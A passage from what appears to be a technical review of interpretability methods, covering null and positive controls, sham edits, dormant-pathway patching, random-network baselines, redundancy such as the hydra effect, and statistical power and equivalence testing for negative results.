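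Directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, which leaves a specificity of only 0.0007 to 0.0011, about 0.1% of the effect of actually changing the cue. The result failed the criterion set in advance, that a null should reproduce clearly less than half of the effect, though it would have passed if the random direction had been the only comparison.

However, the scrambled-label null is stricter than it looks, because scrambling changes the labels but not the measured differences. Every scrambled direction is still a weighted sum of changes that real cue swaps caused, and these changes consist almost entirely of differences between options (R² = 0.95). A scrambled direction therefore still carries information about the cued option, mixed up across several options. The failure shows that most of the effect isn't specific to the tested pair of options, but it doesn't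 show that the effect is unrelated to the cue. Eftekharizadeh calls the comparison a stress test and notes that it is also imperfect because scrambling changes which options are paired with each other.

#### How large were the edits?

Two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. If the state is (3, 1), erasing its component along the first axis moves it by 3, and erasing its component along the second moves it by 1. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of every edit.

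In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical edit along a scrambled direction was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the edit along the cue direction, so size doesn't explain why the scrambled directions did so well. The covariance-matched edits were about 1.9 times as large as the cue edits but had less effect, so size doesn't explain that difference either.

The measurement mattered most for Llama-3.2-1B, the only model that passed. The cue changed its answers much less often, by 29.7 points, although the cued option was about as easy to recover (R² 0.94). The successful intervention replaced the component along v with its value under the other cue instead of erasing it. Its effect of 0.00047 (interval 0.00020 to 0.00075) met every criterion.

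But here the scrambled-label edits were only 0.36 to 0.39 times as large as the cue edits, and the covariance-matched ones were less than a tenth as large. If effects grow in proportion to the edit, a null that reproduces 20% of the effect with an edit 0.37 times as large would reproduce 54% with an edit of equal size. The intervention itself causes this imbalance. The states for the two cues differ on average along v, so replacing the component along v will usually change the state more than replacing the component along a control direction. A fair comparison would have to make the edits equal in size.

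None of these nulls controls for a confound in the cue itself. The model always explains option X, so changing the cue from X to X′ also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer. Even a large specific effect could come from this disagreement rather than from the option named. The experiments therefore do not show whether the explanations use the cue.

### Features that pass the nulls and fail an ablation

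A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most. In October 2026, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the paper with the constant description that predicts itself, tested how much these names establish about the features.

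The experiment trained autoencoders on two layers in each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For each feature, it found the next word that was most over-represented when the feature was active, and accepted the feature if that word was more than four times as frequent as usual. The nulls were random directions, features with scrambled coordinates, noisy copies of real features and features that almost never fire. The test rejected all 16 nulls, one of each kind per layer.

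The next step was to remove accepted features from the model's internal vector and measure how much worse its predictions became. If a feature has a specific role in predicting the word C, then removing it should do more harm where C comes next than elsewhere. The score is

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

where ΔL is the increase in prediction loss in each of the two sets of places. A feature counted as supported if S was above 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. Each accepted feature also had matched controls from the same layer, which fired about as often and as strongly but had a different associated word.

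| Model and layer | Features tested | Supported | Matched controls supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% |

The association with a word is therefore informative, but more than half of the features that passed did not show the specific effect their names suggest. Comparing the features with the 16 nulls did not reveal this because the nulls were easy to reject. Even the noisy copies had lost most of their association with any word.

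The matched controls may slightly exaggerate the gap. If removing a control affected all words equally, S would exceed 1.96 by chance about 2.5% of the time, but only 0.5% of the controls exceeded it. Removing a control probably does the most harm to predictions of that control's own words, which count as "elsewhere" in this score, so the harm lowers S.

The ablation can also miss real effects. As a positive control, the experiment used directions that should directly affect the model's score for the chosen word. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the accepted features. In Pythia-410M, the positive controls often had the wrong relative effect, so they could not validate the test. Activating a feature where it is normally inactive supported 65% of features, and 70% passed at least one of the two interventions. The share of features with a confirmed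 role therefore depends on the intervention.

### Sham edits

In medicine, a sham operation repeats every step of the surgery except the one that should help. A *sham edit* repeats every step of an image edit except removing the suspected cue. If researchers replace the bright grass under the left-hand dogs with dark grass, the matching sham edit replaces it with different bright grass, using the same software and changing the same pixels.

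Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used sham edits in a November 2026 study of image classifiers. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water, so classifiers learn to rely on the background. Wang and Lu ran each picture with its own background and with one of the opposite type. At one layer at a time, they copied the states at the background positions from the edited run into the original run. Let z be the score for the originally predicted class. They measured

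$$W = \frac{z(\text{original}) - z(\text{after copying})}{z(\text{original}) - z(\text{edited picture})}$$

which is 1 if copying the states has the same effect as editing the picture and 0 if it has no effect.

W was high in early layers. Later it fell below 0.2 and stayed there for at least three of the tested layers in 86% to 93% of cases, across two datasets and two kinds of classifier. The drop typically began 57% to 66% of the way through the network. Wang and Lu conclude that by then the background's influence has spread to other positions, so replacing the background's own states can no longer remove it.

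A sham background of the same type did not produce this pattern. The early layers are the important comparison, because if pasting in any new background had caused the effect, the sham states should have changed the score there too.

Wang and Lu also replaced states in other regions. Replacing them in random regions of the same area as the cue did not reproduce the pattern, and replacing them in neighbouring regions had an intermediate effect. If the cue covers more than half of the picture, as many backgrounds do, every region of equal area overlaps it, so Wang and Lu leave such pictures out. A sham edit works for a cue of any size because it uses the cue's own region.

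The depth at which local control disappears also depends on the size of the replaced region. When Wang and Lu enlarged the region, control still dropped, but at later layers.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

A direction can beat random directions and still not be one that the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen when researchers copy only part of an internal vector from another run. If v is a direction of length 1 and the vectors from runs A and B are a and b, copying only the component along v gives

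$$b' = b + (v\cdot a - v\cdot b)\,v$$

In the dog model, neuron 1 is +1 for a dog on the right and −1 for a dog on the left, but no later part of the network uses it, so it is *disconnected*. Neuron 2 is *dormant*: it is 0 for every picture, but raising it would make the model answer "right".

Suppose A shows the dog on the right, so a = (1, 0), and B shows it on the left, so b = (−1, 0). Copying both neurons from A into B gives (1, 0), and the answer stays the same because neuron 2 is still 0. Suppose we instead copy only the component along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The components differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1), and the result is (0, 1). Neuron 2 is now active, and the model answers "right".

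The diagonal correlates with the dog's position because of neuron 1 and influences the answer because of neuron 2. Patching along either neuron alone would do nothing. Copying the whole vector exposes the problem, since the effect then disappears. A random-direction null doesn't expose it, because the diagonal controls the answer better than a random direction would.

Makelov and colleagues argue that such pairs are common in MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. In GPT-2 small, for example, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons feeding 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the layer's output.

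They found a real case with the sentences about Mary and John. They used *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradient descent to find a direction such that patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. In an MLP layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to this task, the method found a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names. The method also succeeded in the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, where further experiments on the mechanism confirmed that the model used the direction.

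The same algebra may explain why a small change to a layer's weights can replace a fact in a language model even if that layer doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so the edit may also work by activating a dormant pathway.

#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. They say even intuitive and desirable explanations meet the definition, so the proposed method can reject explanations that its own proponents consider sound. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They also credit the 2023 paper with advancing the field, and Geiger co-authored its 2024 conference version (Makelov,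 Lange and colleagues, 2024).

Part of the difficulty is that "dormant" depends on the choice of axes. In the example, the answer depends on neuron 2 alone. But the same two neurons can also be described by their components along the two diagonals,

$$p = \frac{n_1 + n_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad q = \frac{n_2 - n_1}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{p + q}{\sqrt 2}$$

Here p and q both vary with the dog's position and both influence the answer, but their effects always cancel. Patching p alone stops them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this description is equivalent, but they find it implausible that every MLP layer between two communicating components would store a variable twice so that the copies cancel.

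On either description, copying the whole vector has no effect, so these neurons don't pass the dog's position to the answer in normal operation. That is enough to reject a claim about what the network uses. Whether the diagonal still "represents" position depends on the definition of representation, and more patching experiments on these two neurons wouldn't settle it.

### Running the same analysis on random networks

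The nulls so far change the intervention. Researchers can instead keep the analysis the same and change the network, for example by running a probe on an untrained copy of the dog model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a permutation-style test. Run the method on the trained network and record a result T, such as a probe's accuracy. Then draw new random weights B times, repeat the whole analysis, including any training of probes, and compute

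$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with a result of at least } T}{1 + B}$$

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network as one of the draws, so p is never zero. With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099. If researchers test 12 layers and divide the usual 0.05 threshold by 12, they need p below about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks.

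#### Sentiment, grammar and geography

The paper's basic demonstration ran a version of BERT with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the token vectors in each layer and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level before correction for the number of tests, and simple probes also performed better than chance.

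In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was significantly better than 100 random versions of the model. Random models can do well because an average of token vectors still shows which words occurred, even if the vectors are random, so a review containing "terrible" remains easy to classify. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so the test may have been too weak to detect it.

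For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers of BERT outperform the random networks. This comparison measures what the trained layers add. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already available from the words themselves and random layers preserve it.

A third experiment probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of named places. The null kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors fed into the first layer, and randomised only the layers above them. R² was about 0.45 for the embeddings alone and still about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline, although the improvement in R² was modest. The gap is so many standard deviations because random networks differ very little from one another on this measure.

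The conclusions researchers can draw depend on which weights they randomise. A trained network could score higher than a fully random one entirely because of its trained embeddings. If it still scores higher than a network that keeps those embeddings and randomises the other layers, the later layers contribute something. Researchers can also reset a single block of layers or compare against a checkpoint from earlier in training.

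A random rotation can show that a score is unrelated to the claim. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested proposed mappings from one language model's internal vectors to another's. A popular similarity score, linear centred kernel alignment, compares the two sets of vectors without using the mapping, so randomly rotating the mapping leaves the score unchanged. The rotated mapping's predictions were worse than a constant guess, with an R² of about −0.96. A test that accepted any mapping with a high similarity score or a high R² accepted 12 of 20 null mappings. The single-position intervention described earlier, which translates a change in one model into the other, rejected all 20 and accepted the genuine mapping in all four settings.

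#### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also do well because it learns the task itself. Hewitt and Liang's *control tasks* (2019) measure this with arbitrary but consistent labels. In the dog example, researchers could assign "left" or "right" to each breed at random and train the probe to predict the breed's label. Layer 12 should not encode these random labels, but a flexible probe can recognise the breeds and memorise the label for each. If it scores 95% on the dogs' real positions and 90% on the control task, most of its success may reflect its capacity to memorise.

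In a control task, new photographs of known breeds have predictable labels, so the probe's score on them shows how much it can memorise. If the label of every photograph were scrambled separately, no probe, however flexible, could do better than chance on new photographs.

#### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

*Dead Salmons* also cites a 2025 result by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found features that seemed interpretable. The BERT experiment suggests why this can happen. Random layers preserve much of the information about which word they received, so a feature that responds to one word, or to a group of related contexts, can come from the text rather than from anything the model learned.

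Features from a network with random weights would make a tougher null for the enrichment test on Pythia. All 16 nulls in that experiment were directions or features in trained models, and most were broken on purpose. A feature from a random network could be strongly associated with a particular next word because text is predictable. It should be less likely to pass an ablation test, because a random network doesn't predict the next word.

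#### Fitting an algorithm to any network

In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that existing interchange intervention methods can, in general, also find explanations in random networks. This happens when researchers may use any nonlinear mapping to translate between the network's internal states and the variables of a proposed algorithm. Interchange interventions have this problem even though they check the network's behaviour, which makes them seem safer than probes.

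Researchers can use a nonlinear mapping to test the earlier hypothesis that a language model adds numbers by carrying the one. The mapping translates a hidden state into two parts, the carry and everything else. The researchers replace the carry with the carry from another sum, translate the result back into a hidden state and let the network continue.

Even a random layer usually gives every input a different state, so a flexible enough mapping can identify the input from the state and compute the carry itself. After the swap, the new combination of carry and remainder may not correspond to any real input, so the mapping can translate it back into a hidden state that makes the later layers give the predicted answer. The hypothesis passes every test as long as some state produces each answer. The mapping has done the arithmetic, so another algorithm would have fitted equally well.

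One response is to restrict the mapping, for example to rotations, as distributed alignment search does. *Dead Salmons* recommends limiting the class of admissible explanations when too many fit the data. But any such restriction assumes something about how networks store information. If the model encodes the carry nonlinearly, a rotation may miss it. Linearity alone also doesn't guarantee that the network uses what the search finds, since the diagonal in the dog example is a linear direction too.

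Testing the mapping on new inputs also helps. A mapping that only memorised its training examples should fail, but one that learned to do the arithmetic itself may still pass. Running the same search on random networks, with the same class of mappings, shows how much the search can achieve when the network is untrained.

#### What beating a random network leaves open

*Dead Salmons* itself calls passing this kind of test a low bar. A trained network can encode the dog's position far better than a random one without using it to answer. The null also has limited value for claims about behaviour, because if a random network can't answer the question at all, almost any explanation that reproduces the trained network's answers will beat the null.

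Several incompatible explanations can also pass the same test. The paper's example is an OR gate whose two units, A and B, both copy an input X of 0 or 1. Suppose researchers look for the circuit behind this behaviour by setting units outside it to zero. Either unit alone reproduces every output. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size.

More interventions help distinguish these explanations. When X is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, which an explanation containing only B can't predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both units predicts every result. It is obvious which interventions to try in this network, but in a large one, duplicate pathways may be active only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

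## When no effect is found: positive controls, redundancy and statistical power

Duplicate pathways are one of several reasons an intervention may change nothing. If researchers swap layer 12's feature map between two photographs and the dog model keeps its original answer, there are at least five possible explanations.

| Why nothing changed | Check |
|---|---|
| Layer 12 is constant over the tested pictures | Measure how much it varies |
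| Another pathway compensates | Remove both pathways together, and look for later components that change |
| The intervention missed the direction that matters | Replace the whole vector, and run a positive control |
| The sample was too small or the measure too coarse | Compute a paired interval and compare it with a margin fixed in advance |
| The later layers ignore layer 12 | Exclude the other four |

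Researchers usually want to report that the later layers don't use layer 12, but no single experiment shows this. Copying the whole feature map at least includes every direction in it, while a push along one direction can miss the directions that later layers use, for example if it follows a neuron with no effect on those layers.

### Two pathways to one answer

Suppose the dog's position reaches the output by two pathways, A and B, and the model answers correctly if their combined score is above 1. In a parallel design, each pathway always adds 3. In a backup design, A normally adds 3, and B adds 3 minus A's contribution.

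| Removed | Score, parallel | Score, backup | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Correct |
| A | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | Correct |
| B | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Correct |
| Both | 0 | 0 | A guess |

Removing either pathway alone never changes the answer, but removing both always does. In the parallel design, removing one pathway lowers the score from 6 to 3, so measuring the score reveals a dependence that measuring accuracy misses. In the backup design, the score stays the same too, and the only sign of compensation is that B's output rises from 0 to 3 when A is removed.

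Testing every pair of components soon takes a lot of compute. A model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs, and testing pairs would still show no effect if a third pathway could also produce the answer. It takes fewer runs to start with both pathways corrupted and restore one at a time. In the parallel design, restoring either A or B brings back the correct answer, but in the backup design only restoring A does, because B's value in the original run was 0. However, restoring one component at a time misses components that work only in combination.

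#### The hydra effect

Large language models behave somewhat like the backup design. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual sentences, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct contribution by applying the model's final step, which turns internal vectors into scores for words, to that layer's output alone. They measured its total effect by replacing the output with values from 15 other prompts and letting the later layers respond.

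The total effect of ablating a layer should be at least as large as the layer's direct contribution, because later layers also lose the input they took from it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation after the Hydra, which grows new heads to replace lost ones. On average, the compensation was only partial.

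They found a second form of compensation that involves no backup. Some late layers normally lower the score of the leading word, and these layers lowered it less when an ablation had already reduced it. Dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, cannot explain the results because the model was trained without it.

A near-zero ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a layer contributes nothing. A report is more informative if it also gives the layer's direct contribution and shows which later layers changed.

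#### Overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term *overdetermination* for behaviour with several causal pathways, each sufficient by itself, and gives the hydra effect as an example. It contrasts this with *underspecification*, in which many predictive models, such as probes, fit the same data equally well.

Philosophers often call the parallel design in the table overdetermination and the backup design preemption. In the parallel design, the model uses both pathways on every picture, whereas in the backup design it normally uses only A. "The model uses A" is therefore true in the backup design even though removing A has no effect.

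*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) provides later evidence of redundancy from an automated circuit search run repeatedly on five Pythia models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as answering D after "A B C D … A B C". In the largest model, three searches on the same kind of input agreed on only 21% to 27% of the connections. Yet across the five models, circuits did about as well on another search's test data as on their own, with performance ratios of 0.990 to 1.017.

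Many connections are therefore replaceable, but whole circuits are not. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed an entire circuit and kept everything else, accuracy was zero for 69 of 75 circuits and at most 0.44% for the rest. A complete backup outside the circuit would have kept accuracy higher. The redundancy seems to consist of alternative connections around a shared core, although instability in the search could also cause some of the disagreement.

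### Detection rates

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests sparse autoencoder features by ablation and uses, as a positive control, directions that should directly affect the score of a feature's associated word. The control's results differ widely between layers. The table shows how often the test detected these directions and how often the control had the wrong sign, meaning that removing a direction harmed other words more than the associated word.

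| Model and layer | Detected | Wrong sign | Chance of a real effect after a null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 17% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | about 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 31% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 48% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If the chance of a real effect was p before the test, the test detects real effects at rate d, and it almost never gives false positives, then after a null

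$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

With p = 0.5, a null result in layer 8 of the smaller model nearly rules out the effect. In layer 8 of the larger model, a null result would barely change the odds of an effect if the detection rate were 0.07.

Even that 0.07 is hard to interpret. Ablation supported 42% of the ordinary features in the same layer, so the test can detect some effects there. But the control intervention failed, usually harming other words more than the intended one. The test's sensitivity in this setting is therefore unknown, and a null result is only weak evidence that there is no effect.

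In layer 4 of Pythia-160M, the test supported 24% of the features. If it detects real effects at the 79% rate the control suggests, the corrected share is 0.24/0.79, or about 30%, so low sensitivity explains little of the shortfall. This correction assumes that real features are as easy to detect as the control directions, which the researchers chose for their strong influence. The detection rates may also be too high, because the researchers relied on the positive control only in settings where it rarely had the wrong sign, and they judged that by the same score they used for detection.

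Of the 222 features that ablation did not support, 100 passed the second test, which activated features where they are normally inactive. Some of these 100 may be false positives, because that test had no matched controls.

#### Does patching respond to the layer?

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether models process rare and common words differently when copying. They copied the internal state at the last position from one prompt into another and measured how often the model gave the first prompt's answer. This rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between pairs of prompts from the same frequency band and pairs from different bands.

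The positive control repeated the patching at every layer, using prompts from the same band with different answers, to check that the effect depends on the layer. In layers 0 to 2 the rate was 0. At the best layer it was 0.92 to 0.98 in the four larger models and about 0.47 in the smallest, which often fails the task even without intervention. Patching therefore distinguishes states that carry the answer from states that do not.

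But the best layer is late, and in some models it is the last or nearly the last. By then the state may already contain the finished answer, and copying it would work equally well even if two different mechanisms had computed it. The layer check therefore shows only that patching can transfer an answer, not that it can tell mechanisms apart.

They built a separate positive control for that by training ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether a model had to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only copying, and ablating the MLP layers damaged only recall, so the two rules relied on different components.

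The circuit search then found the difference in all six. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, whereas connections specific to one frequency band of words gave other bands 81% to 97% of the benefit. This makes it unlikely that the search missed a large difference between rare and common words. It doesn't show that the search could detect a small one, since copying and recall are very different mechanisms.

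### Neutrinos and two readouts

The best positive control uses the same variable with a different readout. IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice, records flashes of light from neutrinos, and a model called PolarBERT compresses each event into 256 numbers. A small network, the direction head, uses these numbers to predict where the neutrino came from. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the 256 numbers and found features with a physical meaning, including one that responds to bright events with little noise.

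Setting this feature to zero raised the average error of the predicted direction by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for removing unrelated features that fire about as often. Replacing the feature's values in noisy events with those from clean events, or the reverse, also had no effect. The result held for the corresponding features in four separately trained autoencoders.

For scale, replacing all 256 numbers with their means moved the predicted direction by 56.4°. That is a change in the prediction, so it isn't quite comparable to the 0.034° net change in error, in which better and worse predictions can cancel. But zeroing some single features does change the error. Zeroing one that fires on many events, and seems to keep the summary in its normal range, raised the error by up to 15°.

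Removing whole families of features, up to 194 at once, also mostly had little effect, so simple duplication among them is a less likely explanation. The exception was one of the four autoencoders, in which removing the bright, low-noise family changed the output by about 10°. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues attribute this to the loss of a feature that the autoencoder needs for accurate reconstruction.

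They then trained a second readout on the same 256 numbers to predict how wrong the direction would be. Removing the bright, low-noise feature raised this predicted error by roughly a third, far more than removing the matched controls did. The feature therefore varies, and removing it changes the vector enough to affect a readout that uses it. Like the masked pictures and rotated shapes in the work on latent reasoning, this second readout shows that the experiment can detect dependence. It is a closer match than most positive controls because it uses the same feature and intervention as the original test.

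### How many questions does a null need?

Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, both normally and after an intervention. If the two scores came from separate sets of 500 questions, the 95% interval for their difference would be about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx \pm 5.0 \text{ points}$$

Asking the same questions twice is much more precise, because questions that stay right or stay wrong add no noise. Only answers that change between right and wrong matter. If 4% do, with as many gains as losses, the interval is about

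$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{500}} \approx \pm 1.8 \text{ points}$$

A real loss must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected, which is 7.1 points for the unpaired comparison and 2.5 for the paired one. Narrowing the paired interval to half a point either way would take about 6,100 questions.

If none of the 500 answers changes, the 95% upper limit on the rate of change is about 0.6%.

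A model's answer can be too coarse a measure of an edit's effect. Eftekharizadeh found that small edits left the written explanations of Qwen3-1.7B exactly unchanged in 1,126 of 1,164 comparisons. The model always wrote the most probable next word, so its text stayed the same until a different word became the most probable. The probabilities can shift long before that happens, as the score does when the dog model loses one of two parallel pathways. A deliberately large edit did change the text, which shows that edits can affect the output, but it doesn't show that the effect of an edit of the tested size would be visible in the text.

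A test can miss an effect because the test set has too few of the inputs needed to show it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* excluded 191 of its 600 selected features because their word or word fragment appeared too few times in the test text. For 118 of them, the fragment was the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in one article used to name the features but never in the test text. Counting all 191 as failures would have lowered the share of supported features from 45% to 31%.

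#### A nonsignificant result can hide a larger effect

Bayat Makou and colleagues estimated that their main test had 80% power only for advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They did find a small advantage of this size, as connections that the search selected for only one frequency band helped more with that band than with others. They suspect that resample ablation caused this, partly because the advantage was no longer significant with zero or mean ablation.

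The results for Pythia-410M are less clear. The advantage was 1.6 points with resample ablation and 6.8 points with mean ablation, but the larger estimate was not significant. With zero ablation the advantage was almost zero, but the added connections raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points on any band, so there was almost no gain to compare. Zero ablation is a fairer test in the smaller Pythia-160M, where the connections added 12.7 points both on their own band and on the others.

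Bayat Makou and colleagues avoid this mistake on a second task, choosing between "is" and "are". One model's advantage was significant with resample ablation but not with zero ablation. They compared the two advantages directly and found no significant difference (p = 0.22), so they do not conclude that the methods disagree.

#### Equivalence tests

Researchers use an ordinary test to check whether the data rule out an effect of zero, and an *equivalence test* to check whether they rule out every effect large enough to matter. For an equivalence test, researchers first fix a margin, say 2 points. They then compute a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

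In the paired example with 500 questions, if 10 answers get worse and 10 get better, the interval runs from −1.5 to +1.5 points and the result passes the equivalence test. If 12 get worse and 8 get better, the estimate is −0.8 points and the interval runs from about −2.3 to +0.7. In that case, the experiment was too small to show either a significant loss or equivalence.

Viveiros and colleagues' criterion for latent tokens, accuracy within 2 points of normal, applies to the estimate and not to its confidence interval. On V*, which has 191 questions, the interval would be ±3.8 points if a tenth of the answers changed, so even an estimated difference of exactly zero couldn't establish equivalence within 2 points.

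An effect can also be statistically significant but negligible. When Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue direction in Qwen3-8B, the effect was 0.000116 (interval 0.000008 to 0.000224), on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue. Eftekharizadeh had set a margin of ±0.10 in advance, but applied it to the null directions and not to the cue direction. The cue direction's effect is well within that margin.

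The margin should depend on the claim being tested. If a model scores 80% with pictures and would score 50% by guessing, a 2-point loss is a fifteenth of the 30 points it could lose. That loss may be small enough to support the claim that the model does not rely on this variable, but not the claim that it makes no use of it at all. Researchers must choose the margin before seeing the interval, because they can always find one wide enough afterwards.

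### Is "not established" too weak?

Eftekharizadeh proposed in September 2026 that positive and negative results should follow different rules. A positive result supports a causal claim only if it beats its controls, including scrambled-label nulls, in a fair comparison. A failed test means only that the claim is "not established" for the intervention, location, strength and measure tested. The explanation might still depend on the cue through another direction, a nonlinear code or components that were not tested.

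This caution applies to the study it came from. Its main interventions changed one direction at one token, while the cue remained in the prompt, where the model could read it again. When Eftekharizadeh instead copied whole components between runs, the results still could not rule out a cue-specific part of about 2% of the natural effect. For another method, the study required the signal to clear two thresholds of 2.0 before interpretation. The signal reached only 0.57 and 1.85, so that method supports no conclusion.

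But applying the rule everywhere would make a claim about a network almost impossible to refute. It would also give a null result the same weight whether the test detects 7% of known effects or all of them. Several situations justify stronger negative conclusions.

The clearest evidence that a network does not use a variable is a proof from the network's structure. In the small adding network, the unit that holds i + j has an output weight of 0, so no intervention on it can change the answer.

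It is also easier to show that a model doesn't need a variable than that the model doesn't use it, because the first claim holds even if a backup pathway compensates for the variable's loss. For example, shuffling the DINOv3 registers between images left classification accuracy unchanged, so the model doesn't need their content for that task.

The neutrino study comes close to a third case. The direction head reads only the 256 numbers, so no information can bypass an intervention on all of them. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also have matched controls, four autoencoders and a second readout that does respond, so they can go beyond "not established" and conclude that removing the bright, low-noise feature makes practically no difference to the average direction error. They can't extend this conclusion to brightness in general, because a linear probe on all 256 numbers still recovers an event's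 total charge, a measure of its brightness, with an R² of 0.96. The direction head could be using that information in a form spread across many features.
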